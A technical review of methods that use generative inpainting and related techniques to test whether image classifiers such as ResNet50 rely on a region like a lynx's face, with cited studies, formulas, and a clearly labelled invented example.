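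The second way is to train or fine-tune a diffusion model for inpainting. Stable Diffusion's inpainting version, its successor SDXL and the newer FLUX.1 Fill take the photograph, the mask and a text prompt. The prompt can steer the model away from a class. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, a 2026 study of software that identifies individual jaguars, used FLUX.1 Fill to replace the animals with jungle. Its prompt described the vegetation and added "no animals". The study repeated each completion with three seeds to see whether the result depended on the particular plants. To vary a lynx's face, the prompt could be "an animal's face", which names the part but not the class.

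Two technical details matter more here than in photo editing. *Underdraw* (2026), which completes partly hidden shapes in icons, ran SDXL at a "strength" of 0.99. In the standard software, any strength below 1 mixes some of the input into the starting noise, so the face should be blanked out beforehand. Models like SDXL also compress and decompress the whole picture, which slightly changes the area outside the box. Pasting the original pixels back there solves this.

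### Resolution, cost and variety

The times below come from different computers, so only large differences mean much.

| Generator | How it uses the context | Source of variety | Picture size in pixels | Time per completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAN with latent search | Searches for a code whose image matches | Random starting codes | 64 × 64 for the lynx | One search |
| DeepFill-v1 | Takes the photograph and mask as input | None | 256 × 256 | 0.2 s |
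| VAE | Encodes the damaged photograph | Random codes | Depends on the model | One pass |
| Unlabelled diffusion | Reinserts the known pixels at every step | Random noise | Often 256 × 256 | Often hundreds of steps |
| SDXL inpainting | Takes the photograph, mask and prompt as input | Random noise | 1024 × 1024 | 2.45 s |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Takes the photograph, mask and prompt as input | Random noise | 1024 × 1024 | 23.70 s |

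The last two times come from *Underdraw* and were measured on an Nvidia A100 processor. At those speeds, 64 lynx faces take under three minutes with SDXL and about 25 minutes with FLUX.1 Fill. Repeating the test on 1,000 photographs would take 44 hours with SDXL and nearly 18 days with FLUX.1 Fill. Newer hardware helps, and Wang and colleagues report 2.91 seconds per image on an H200 for their inpainter, which is built on FLUX.1 Fill and also takes 50 steps.

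Other models need far fewer steps. According to *TGIF2* (2026), a collection of inpainted forgeries, FLUX.1 [schnell] needs only one to four and still produced better inpaintings on average than FLUX.1 Fill. *InverFill* (2026) improves inpainting with models that run the network only twice. But FLUX.1 [schnell] is fast partly because of adversarial training, which in GANs can make the generated images less varied, so anyone using it for this test should first measure how varied its completions are.

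High resolution is of limited benefit because ResNet50 normally receives pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* enlarged its pictures to 512 × 512 for Stable Diffusion and shrank them again before classifying them. Shrinking discards most of the extra pixels, so higher resolution adds little once a generator avoids the blur of a 64 × 64 picture, as all the newer ones in the table do.

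*EquiReg* (2025) measures variety in a simple way, by generating ten completions per photograph and averaging the LPIPS difference over all 45 pairs. This measure reflects the shape of a face better than Thakur and Fischmeister's colour histograms do, although artifacts can also raise it. The result also depends on the size of the hole. *DiverseFlow* (2025), a method for making samples more varied, had a limited effect on portraits when the hole was small, because few other completions would fit.

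Independent draws can also miss some of the possible completions. *Score-Regularized Joint Sampling with Importance Weights for Flow Matching* (2025) generated 1,000 independent FLUX.1 Fill completions for each of ten photographs to map the range of possible results. Sets of ten completions that the method had made to differ from one another covered this range better than independent ones. Such a set is good for finding an unusual face that changes the classifier's decision, but it would distort the estimate of how often the decision stays the same unless each face is weighted to correct for the way the set was sampled.

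### Forty ways to hide a region

The most systematic comparison of fillings comes from research on scoring saliency maps. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tested five:

- the average colour of the dataset
- the corresponding piece of a random training photograph
- a single colour drawn at random from the photograph itself
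- a classical algorithm from the cv2 software library that extends the surrounding pixels into the hole
- a diffusion model that receives no class label and uses RePaint

They divided each photograph into $n$ regions, replaced them in random order and tracked the probability of the original class $\hat c$. Their score, R-OMS (short for "reference out-of-model-scope"), is the area under this curve, averaged over random orders $\pi$:

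$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n} P_{\hat c}\left(x_{\pi,s}\right)\right],$$

where $x_{\pi,s}$ is the picture with $s$ original regions left. A high score means that the classifier holds on to its original class for longer.

Blücher and colleagues then varied one choice at a time and recorded how far the score moved.

| Choice | Typical spread in the score |
| --- | --- |
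| Filling | 0.188 |
| Number of regions | 0.074 |
| Classifier | 0.055 |
| Shape of the regions | 0.037 |

How the regions were filled mattered about two and a half times as much as their number and five times as much as their shape. The figure for the classifier may understate the effect of changing classifiers, because it comes from two ResNet50s that differ only in their training. The third classifier, a vision transformer, was used only in a side experiment.

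The two ResNet50s reacted differently to flat colours. The standard one quickly stopped predicting the original class. The other, which had more elaborate training with altered pictures, kept predicting it confidently even when much of the photograph was covered. Whether a grey patch is a bad filling therefore depends on the classifier as well as on how the picture looks to a person. Diffusion scored highest for both networks. Pieces of other photographs looked natural on their own but scored poorly because they didn't match the rest of the picture.

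The choice of filling also changed which saliency method appeared best. Blücher and colleagues ranked the methods on 100 ImageNet photographs using 40 set-ups, which combined the five fillings, four region counts and the two ResNet50s. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings when they removed the most important regions first and 23 when they removed the least important first.

In one example with the most important regions removed first, integrated gradients ranked first of three methods when pieces of other photographs filled the gaps, and last when diffusion filled them. With the least important regions removed first, the same change moved it from last to first. Blücher and colleagues point out that a suitable choice of set-up could make almost any method win. They reduced the number of rankings to seven by subtracting the score for one removal order from the score for the other, which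 cancels much of the filling's effect. A survival rate for a single box has no second score to subtract, so the filling's effect remains.

### A reliable picture or restored evidence?

The R-OMS score is only the probability the classifier gives the original class, and a redrawn lynx face raises it just as an intact coat does. Blücher and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the altered pictures are reliable, meaning that the classifier can still use what remains of the original, but the generator may have raised the score by restoring what was erased. Like Fréchet inception distance, R-OMS doesn't penalise a generator for this.

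They warn that natural-looking fillings also introduce bias. Whatever a diffusion model draws will resemble some class, and the classifier shifts towards that class, so a photograph of a dog might end up classified as a duck. They suggest averaging over several completions, which multiplies the computation. They think the bias doesn't affect R-OMS, because the class that appears is unrelated to the original one. That is reasonable when the fillings are pieces of random photographs, but less convincing when a diffusion model is given an image with a spotted coat still visible, since it will most likely draw more of the lynx.

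Their side experiment provides some evidence that diffusion's high scores didn't come mainly from restoring the missing evidence. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and can leave some of them out, so nothing has to be drawn in their place. Leaving patches out and filling them in with diffusion gave very similar scores, and the network's internal representations of the remaining patches were also very similar. If diffusion had restored a lot of evidence, its scores should have been clearly higher.

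This result may not carry over to the lynx. It is an average, so misleading features in some pictures could cancel out lynx features added in others. The experiment also replaced random regions, whereas the lynx test replaces one compact region chosen because it matters to the classifier's decision. Diffusion scored lower with a few large regions than with many small ones, and lower still when the regions followed the outlines of objects, so a box over a whole face is one of its harder cases.

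The classical cv2 algorithm can't draw a face, yet Blücher and colleagues count both it and diffusion among the reliable fillings. Much of the benefit of inpainting therefore seems to come from avoiding flat patches and contradictory content, which is consistent with the results for linear and GAN filling on CIFAR-10. Some of diffusion's remaining lead could come from restoring the evidence that was removed.

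A generator that takes more compute isn't necessarily better either. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) examined versions of integrated gradients that use a generative model to create the path from a starting image to the photograph. Straight paths from random noise did as well or better across three datasets and two classifiers. The advantage credited to the generator came mainly from replacing the usual black starting image with noise. Inpainting uses generators differently, but the same mistake is possible whenever a new filling changes several things at once.

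### Classes the generator can't draw

A generator can also fail because it hasn't learned what the class looks like. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* tested this by generating 20 pictures from the name of each ImageNet class with Stable Diffusion, and kept the class if the classifier recognised at least half of them. Of the 1,000 classes, 661 passed with ResNet and VGG and 704 passed with a vision transformer, so some of the failures come from the classifier. Inpainting is also easier than drawing from a name alone, because the visible part of the animal provides clues.

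In *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) used diffusion models, mainly Stable Diffusion 1.5, to create extra training pictures for classifiers. The models handled general categories such as "bird" well, but for a specific bird such as the sage thrasher, they often produced distorted pictures or, worse, convincing pictures of the wrong species. Blood cell types were difficult even after fine-tuning, because they differ only in subtle features such as the shape of the nucleus.

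On a collection of photographs of 810 species of animals, plants and fungi, all four methods lowered the classifier's accuracy, from 41.9% to between 32.9% and 39.0%. With the same photographs grouped into 123 broader orders, the best method raised accuracy slightly, from 55.0% to 55.4%. Accuracy after training is an indirect measure of how correct the pictures are, but the pattern fits the examples.

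If the completion model produces a convincing bird of the wrong species, a classifier that correctly stops predicting the original species will look as if it lacks invariance. The people judging the completions need to know the species, since an ordinary viewer may see nothing wrong.

Generators also handle some classes better than others. In *From Diffusion to One-Step Generation* (2025), completions of deer and ships came closer to the originals than those of dogs and trucks. A difference in survival rate between two classes may therefore be partly due to the generator. Fine-tuning the generator on real examples can help. In Li and colleagues' tests with one, five or ten photographs per bird species, the best method with a fine-tuned generator averaged 53.7% accuracy, compared with 46.7% for the best method without one. However, fine-tuning on a single class has the same drawback as using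 a class label.

### A medical benchmark

The largest recent review of diffusion inpainting is in medical imaging. Mangussi and colleagues surveyed 60 studies and tested ten models on brain scans and microscope images of stomach tissue at 256 × 256 pixels. They removed pixels at random, in stripes, or by brightness. They trained each model on the same kind of damage and measured how closely it restored the original.

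The table shows peak signal-to-noise ratios, in decibels, for five of the models on the brain scans. A ratio 10 decibels higher means a tenth of the squared error.

| Model | Random pixels | Stripes | Brightest pixels | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeuroLIT | 45.0 | 44.9 | 40.0 | 0.08 |
| TPDM | 44.3 | 44.6 | 39.9 | 0.06 |
| PathoPainter | 43.0 | 40.7 | 23.7 | 1.9 |
| DM_Inpainting | 42.2 | 42.3 | 20.5 | 1.9 |
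| IR-SDE | 11.7 | 11.8 | 14.2 | 3.7 |

The slowest of these five models was also the worst, and the two best took less than a tenth of a second, so diffusion doesn't have to be slow. Mangussi and colleagues write that the relative performance of the leading models remained stable across the three kinds of damage. On the brain scans, that is true of NeuroLIT and TPDM, but the scores of PathoPainter and DM_Inpainting fell by about 20 decibels when the brightest pixels were missing. That condition resembles the lynx test most in that the hidden content determines where the hole is, but none of the three conditions resembles a single box over a face.

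The scores can also favor the wrong model for an invariance test. If the missing content is equally likely to be $A$ or $B$, and the squared error between them is $d^2$, a model that draws one of them at random has an expected error of $d^2/2$. A model that always draws their average shows neither $A$ nor $B$, but its error is only $d^2/4$, which is 3 decibels better.

Mangussi and colleagues didn't measure how much the completions vary from run to run. They note that diffusion models can naturally produce several plausible reconstructions of the same region, and that medical inpainting researchers have left this ability largely unexplored.

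## Which checks separate the classifier's invariance from the completion's contribution?

A survival rate of 75% could reflect the classifier's tolerance, the remaining context or evidence that the generator restored. Seven checks can distinguish most of these cases, and most of the checks need only more completions and classifier runs. No published study appears to apply all seven to the same photographs.

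### Seven checks

Count every completion, including those that lose the class, since even a low survival rate can fill a gallery with survivors.

The next check is to redraw boxes of the same size and shape elsewhere in the photograph. This measures how often redrawing changes the predicted class through seams, lost detail or odd textures. If redrawing random boxes changes the class as often as redrawing the face, the changes probably have little to do with faces. If the class nearly always stays the same in both cases, the face may have been no more important than any other region. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used a strict version of this control in a study of classifiers' internal layers. For each region of interest, they chose five random regions with the same area and no overlap. They also tested an adjacent region and found an intermediate effect, so random boxes should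 be some distance from the face.

Hiding the face without drawing a new one tests whether the context is enough for the classifier to choose lynx. Several plain fillings, such as different flat colours and a classical algorithm that extends the surrounding fur into the hole, are better than a single grey box. If lynx remains the top class with nearly all of them, the context is enough, and the generated faces may have contributed nothing. The opposite result is harder to interpret, because an unfamiliar patch can make a classifier drop a class that the context would otherwise support.

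The reverse check is to paste only the generated face onto a plain grey canvas. If ResNet50 classifies the image as a lynx, the completion contains enough evidence for the class by itself. The original face, pasted onto the same canvas, serves as a control. If ResNet50 can't recognise even the original face without its surroundings, its failure on the generated face doesn't show that the completion lacks evidence.

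Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, automated a similar two-sided comparison. Their method reconstructs one full image from the selected region and another from the rest, then labels both with the unchanged classifier. If the selection is good, only the first image keeps the original class. They don't retrain the classifier because the mask itself can reveal the class. In one example, a retrained classifier reached 72% accuracy from a single irrelevant pixel whose position encoded the class. However, they train their generators partly to make the classifier predict the original class, which favors completions that add evidence for it. Using this design for the lynx test would need generators that have never received the classifier's output.

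Another check is to put a different animal's face in the box, such as a cougar's or a dog's. If ResNet50 still predicts lynx, the context outweighs the face, and the prediction's survival with lynx faces is not evidence of tolerance. If the prediction changes to match the new face, the original survival rate depended on the generator drawing lynx features.

People or an independent model then have to judge what the generator drew, without knowing the classifier's predictions. It helps to record features such as muzzle colour as well as the kind of animal, so that the survival rate can be broken down. A model is cheaper than people for simple questions. For one dataset, Wang and Lu needed backgrounds without animals, so they inpainted three versions of each and ran an object detector on them. They kept the version with the lowest detector confidence that an animal was present, and rejected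 all three if that confidence was 0.20 or higher. They also inspected 100 image pairs by eye for each dataset and editing method, and revised the settings if more than 5% failed. They did this before the main analysis, so the results couldn't influence which pairs they accepted.

A final check is to repeat the test with a second generator. If the survival rate changes a lot, it partly reflects the generator. A similar rate is weaker evidence of the classifier's invariance, because two generators trained on similar photographs may both tend to produce the same typical faces.

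### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Generator A redraws the lynx's face 64 times, and ResNet50 still predicts lynx for 48 of the pictures. A researcher concludes that the classifier tolerates many different lynx faces, then runs the other checks.

| Change to the photograph | Pictures | Still classified as lynx |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generator A redraws the face | 64 | 48 (75%) |
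| Generator A redraws random boxes of equal size | 64 | 61 (95%) |
| Plain fillings hide the face | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Generator A's surviving faces on a grey canvas | 48 | 41 (85%) |
| A cougar's face replaces the lynx's | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Generator B redraws the face | 64 | 33 (52%) |

Redrawing a random box changes the predicted class only 5% of the time, so seams and lost detail explain few of the 16 cases where redrawing the face lost the class. The coat alone is rarely enough for the classifier to predict the class. Most of the redrawn faces that kept the class are enough without the coat, and the prediction nearly always changes when the face is a cougar's. The researcher's conclusion could still be right, since a classifier that relies on faces may accept a wide range of them. But the drop to 52% with generator B needs an explanation, which the judges' descriptions provide.

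| What the judges see | Drawn by A | Still lynx | Drawn by B | Still lynx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lynx's face with a dark muzzle | 44 | 43 | 30 | 29 |
| Lynx's face with a pale muzzle | 8 | 1 | 26 | 3 |
| Something else | 12 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 64 | 48 | 64 | 33 |

ResNet50 accepts nearly every dark muzzle and few pale ones, regardless of which generator produced them. The survival rate was 75% mainly because generator A rarely produces a pale muzzle. The original conclusion therefore doesn't hold. ResNet50 tolerates variation among dark-muzzled faces, but its prediction seems to depend on the muzzle.

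Generator A alone would have left this uncertain, because 1 survivor among 8 pale muzzles gives a 95% interval of 2% to 47% for the true survival rate. Generator B's 3 of 26 gives a narrower interval, 4% to 29%. The pale faces might also share some other unusual feature, such as blur, so the researcher should still lighten the muzzle in accepted pictures and change nothing else.

If the classifier had still predicted lynx for 18 of the 20 plain fillings and 15 of the 20 cougar faces, the context would have been the main explanation, and the faces would hardly have mattered.

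### A hypothesis test with inpainted draws

*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) presents a statistical test for whether a region matters. The test compares the classifier's score for the original photograph with its scores for versions in which the region has been redrawn. The null hypothesis is that, for any threshold, the original's score is no more likely to exceed it than a redrawn version's score is.

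The test is one-sided because only an unusually high original score counts against the null hypothesis. Let $t$ be the lynx score of the original and $\tilde t_1, \dots, \tilde t_K$ the scores of $K$ completions. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : \tilde t_k \ge t\}}{K+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the completions that score at least as high as the original. If none of 64 completions does, the p-value is 1/65, or about 0.015, and the face counts as important at the usual 5% level. If 32 do, it is 33/65, or about 0.51, and the test doesn't reject the null hypothesis.

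Unlike the survival rate, this test depends on the score rather than the top class. If all 64 completions kept the class lynx but scored slightly below the original, the survival rate would be 100%, even though the face would count as important under this test. Both results would be correct, because the face raises the score but the class doesn't depend on its exact pixels.

When researchers test many regions, some will look important by chance. Burns and colleagues limit the false discovery rate, which is the average share of reported regions that are false findings. Their main tool is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

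$$\hat p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{N}\,\alpha,$$

and reports that region and all those before it. For five regions with p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.60 and a target rate $\alpha$ of 0.2, the limits are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20, so the procedure reports the first three. The guarantee covers independent tests and many kinds of positively related ones.

The One-Shot Feature Test needs only one completion per region. It was used in the image experiment because drawing many completions for every region was too slow. The test subtracts the classifier's score for the completion from its score for the original. If a region is unimportant, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative differences indicates how many of the large positive ones arose by chance. Suppose 25 regions have a difference of at least 2, and 3 regions have a difference of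 −2 or lower. The estimated false discovery rate is then $(1+3)/25 = 0.16$, which is below a target of 0.2.

They applied it to 50 ImageNet photographs and the classifier Inception v3. With a target of 0.2, the test selected 72 of 222 hand-chosen regions. The strict guarantee requires independent differences, which regions of the same photograph don't provide. The inpainter, the Contextual Attention GAN, also always returns the same completion for the same hole, so the reasoning about chance differences holds only loosely.

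The test can also select a region because of a bad completion. In a photograph of an airship, replacing the airship lowered the probability of the class from 0.970 to 0.052. The inpainter filled a patch of empty sky unrealistically, which lowered the probability to 0.811, and the test selected that patch too. Small changes to the box also affected which regions were selected. When Burns and colleagues shifted automatically chosen boxes diagonally by one pixel, the sets of selected regions had an average intersection over union of only 0.749.

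They suggest filtering out such completions with a separate model that judges realism, such as a GAN's discriminator. That would probably remove the completion with the strange sky, but it wouldn't remove one that restores the evidence, because a convincing new lynx face is realistic.

### What a failure to reject leaves open

A high p-value does not prove invariance. If the generator produces a convincing lynx face every time, the completions may score as high as the original even when ResNet50 depends entirely on the face.

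Duplicate evidence can have the same effect. One photograph in Burns and colleagues shows two impalas, and their test selected only the one on the right. Replacing the left impala barely changed the probability of "impala" with the right one still visible. This doesn't show that the classifier would ignore the left impala if it were alone.

The test may also have too little power to find a real effect. In one simulation, with correlated features and a model whose output changes in jumps, the version with repeated draws found none of the important features. It used 100 draws for each of 100 features, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101. With a target of 0.2, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could report either no features or at least five, which may explain part of the failure.

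To support a claim of invariance, the researcher has to assume that the classifier is not invariant until the data show otherwise. One could decide in advance that the classifier is tolerant if it keeps the class for at least 90% of lynx faces, and accept the claim only if the whole 95% interval lies above 90%. With 64 completions, the classifier would have to keep the class for at least 63.

### Redrawing the region as the runner-up class

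*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, by Danielle Cohen, Hila Chefer and Lior Wolf, scores saliency maps by inserting another class into the image. If the classifier ranks cougar second for the lynx photograph, Stable Diffusion redraws the most salient area with "cougar" as its prompt. A good map should mark an area where this changes the prediction to cougar. A change to any other class scores zero, so a map gets no credit when odd pixels cause a misclassification. The metric also leaves out photographs whose second-ranked class Stable Diffusion can't draw recognisably.

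The method first reduces the saliency map to patches of 16 × 16 pixels, because the inpainter copes badly with scattered single pixels. It then redraws between 10% and 50% of the patches, starting with the most salient. Whenever the prediction changes to the runner-up, a weight checks that the redrawn area was responsible:

$$w = \frac{|R' \cap (R \cup M)|}{|R'|}.$$

Here $M$ is the redrawn area, and $R$ and $R'$ are the areas most relevant to "cougar" in the original photograph and the new one, respectively. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 196 patches, so 10% is about 20. If 15 of the 20 patches in $R'$ lie in $M$ and one of the other five lies in $R$, the weight is 16/20 = 0.8.

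One weakness of the metric is that it takes $R$ and $R'$ from the saliency method it is evaluating. A method that always marked the centre of the picture would get a weight of 1 whenever the class changed, even if the centre was unrelated to the change.

Cohen and colleagues used random maps as a baseline, since a sound metric should rate real saliency methods well above them. They scaled each metric's scores from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between the real methods' average score and the random map's. For ResNet-50, the distance was 0.49 with inpainting, 0.43 with blurring, 0.26 with deletion and 0.22 with average colour. Inpainting's lead was largest for an AlexNet network that classifies cats and dogs, at 0.69 against 0.32 for the next best. For a vision transformer, blurring and average colour did about as well as inpainting. The scaled distances don't show how large the original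 differences were.

The shape of the hole may explain some of this separation. Random maps select patches scattered across the picture, while real maps often select compact areas, and a compact hole gives Stable Diffusion more room to draw a cougar. The hole's shape could also explain why SmoothGrad, whose maps are scattered, ranked first among the methods for ordinary convolutional networks under the older metrics but not under this one. Cohen and colleagues instead attribute its earlier success to the unnatural pictures that the older metrics produce. Random maps made of compact boxes would help settle the question, and the lynx test should use such boxes for the same reason.

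In a user study, 22 participants gave 656 responses, each a choice between two saliency maps for the same photograph. The new metric ranked one map higher and an older metric ranked the other higher, and participants chose the map that better matched the picture and its classification. They overwhelmingly preferred the map ranked higher by the new metric, and they mostly agreed with one another. This supports the claim that the new metric identifies maps people find convincing. Cohen and colleagues also take it as evidence that these maps are faithful to the classifier, but the study doesn't support that claim, because the participants had no way of knowing which pixels the classifier had used.

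For the lynx, the method would be most useful if people also judged what the inpainted box shows. If they see a cougar's face and ResNet50 still predicts lynx, the context is keeping the prediction unchanged. If they see no cougar, the prediction may have stayed the same because the inpainter failed to produce one.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids generators by using a dataset of rendered cartoon birds, each with a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail. The part designs allow 2,592 combinations, 50 of which serve as species. Researchers can render the same bird without its beak, in the same pose and light, so there is no seam and no missing region to fill in by guesswork.

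A bird without a beak would be unfamiliar to a classifier that had seen only complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore included incomplete birds in the 50,000 training images and labelled each with every species that shares the remaining parts. They knew which parts are enough to identify each species, so when a classifier named the right species without the beak, they could tell whether the remaining parts were sufficient evidence. They also removed objects from the background and counted an object as unimportant if the score for the species fell by less than 5%.

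This answers the question about context almost perfectly, but not the one about different faces. Every bird of a species has the same beak, so there are no alternative beaks that a classifier should accept. Someone would have to render new ones and decide which still belong to the species. The results also come from classifiers trained on cartoon birds, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset doesn't fully represent natural images. They tried more realistic textures and backgrounds, but these hardly changed their measurements.

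### Classifiers trained with missing patches

The same three researchers later adapted the idea to real photographs in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024). They divided each photograph into patches, usually 16, and fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers with one random patch blanked out in half of the pictures. This training makes blank patches familiar to the classifier, so a lower score after deletion mostly reflects the missing content.

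When the researchers deleted the most damaging patch in each photograph, the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 41.9%. After fine-tuning, it fell from 76.9% to 54.0%. The drop shrank from 34 points to 23, which suggests that about a third of the original drop came from the model's unfamiliarity with blank patches. So if a classifier fails when a grey box hides the lynx's face, the box itself may be part of the reason, and the failure may not mean that the coat wasn't enough.

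Fine-tuning changes the classifier, so the result may not apply to the original one. The original and fine-tuned versions of ResNet-50 were fairly similar, though. Their probabilities for the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Fine-tuning took about seven hours, and a face that spans several patches would need new training with larger boxes, because the method deletes single patches from a fixed grid. The method also can't test whether the classifier tolerates different faces, because it never fills the deleted region.

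The researchers also ranked the patches in each photograph by how much deleting them lowered the score, and compared this ranking with the saliency maps. For ResNet-50, the best of the saliency methods that work with any classifier had an average rank correlation of only 0.25. A box chosen for reconstruction from such a map could easily miss the patch that matters most.

### Matched composites

A composite replaces part of a picture with part of another real photograph. Wang and Lu used two existing composite datasets. Waterbirds contains birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In its training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so a classifier can learn to use the background as a shortcut. UrbanCars similarly combines cars with backgrounds and extra objects. Because the layers are separate, the researchers can change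 the background without changing any pixel of the bird, or remove an object and restore the real background behind it.

Even without a generator, the replacement content can add evidence. Wang and Lu usually replaced a water background with land, or the reverse. Land is evidence for a landbird in this dataset, so replacing water with land removes support for the waterbird class and adds support for the landbird class. They therefore repeated the analysis with backgrounds chosen without regard to the bird's class.

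Composites require separate layers or careful cutting, and someone has to decide in advance which part of the picture to study. For the lynx, one could paste in faces from photographs of other lynxes. These faces would be real and probably more varied than generated ones, but few would match the pose and lighting, and the seams could affect the classifier.

Wang and Lu also used these pairs to trace a cue through the classifier's layers. They ran the classifier once on the original picture and once on the version without the cue. At a chosen layer, they copied the internal values at the cue's location from the second run into the first and let the classifier finish. They then measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

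$$W_l = \frac{z - z_l}{z - z_{\text{removed}}}.$$

Here $z$ is the score of the predicted class for the original picture, $z_{\text{removed}}$ is its score without the cue, and $z_l$ is its score after the swap at layer $l$. Suppose "waterbird" scores 8 over water and 5 over land. A swap at an early layer that lowers the score to 5.6 removes 80% of this 3-point effect, while a swap at a late layer that lowers it only to 7.7 removes 10%.

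In 86% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the dataset and network, this share fell to 20% or less and stayed there for at least three of the layers tested. The median starting point for this drop was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, enough of the cue's influence had spread to other locations that changing the original location no longer undid it. The percentages cover only pairs in which removing the cue had clearly lowered the score.

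The paper's subtitle, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", could mislead, because the cue stays in the input and Wang and Lu remove only its trace at a later layer. A classifier can't use a cue that is missing from the input. Some spreading is also unsurprising, because each layer combines information from neighbouring locations. Wang and Lu tested this by enlarging the area they swapped, and the loss of control came later but still occurred. Swaps at random locations or with a different background of the same type didn't produce the same pattern.

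They also compared their two methods of choosing a replacement background on 2,312 pairs. The depths at which control was lost under the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.79, but differed by more than a tenth of the network's depth in about 40% of pairs. The choice of replacement therefore affects individual measurements even when all the content is real.

For reconstruction, the tracing results matter mainly for choosing where to put the box. Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from a late layer, where a location can still stand out after it has stopped affecting the decision. Redrawing the photograph avoids part of this problem because it changes the input before the first layer, so the change reaches every later computation that depends on the redrawn pixels.
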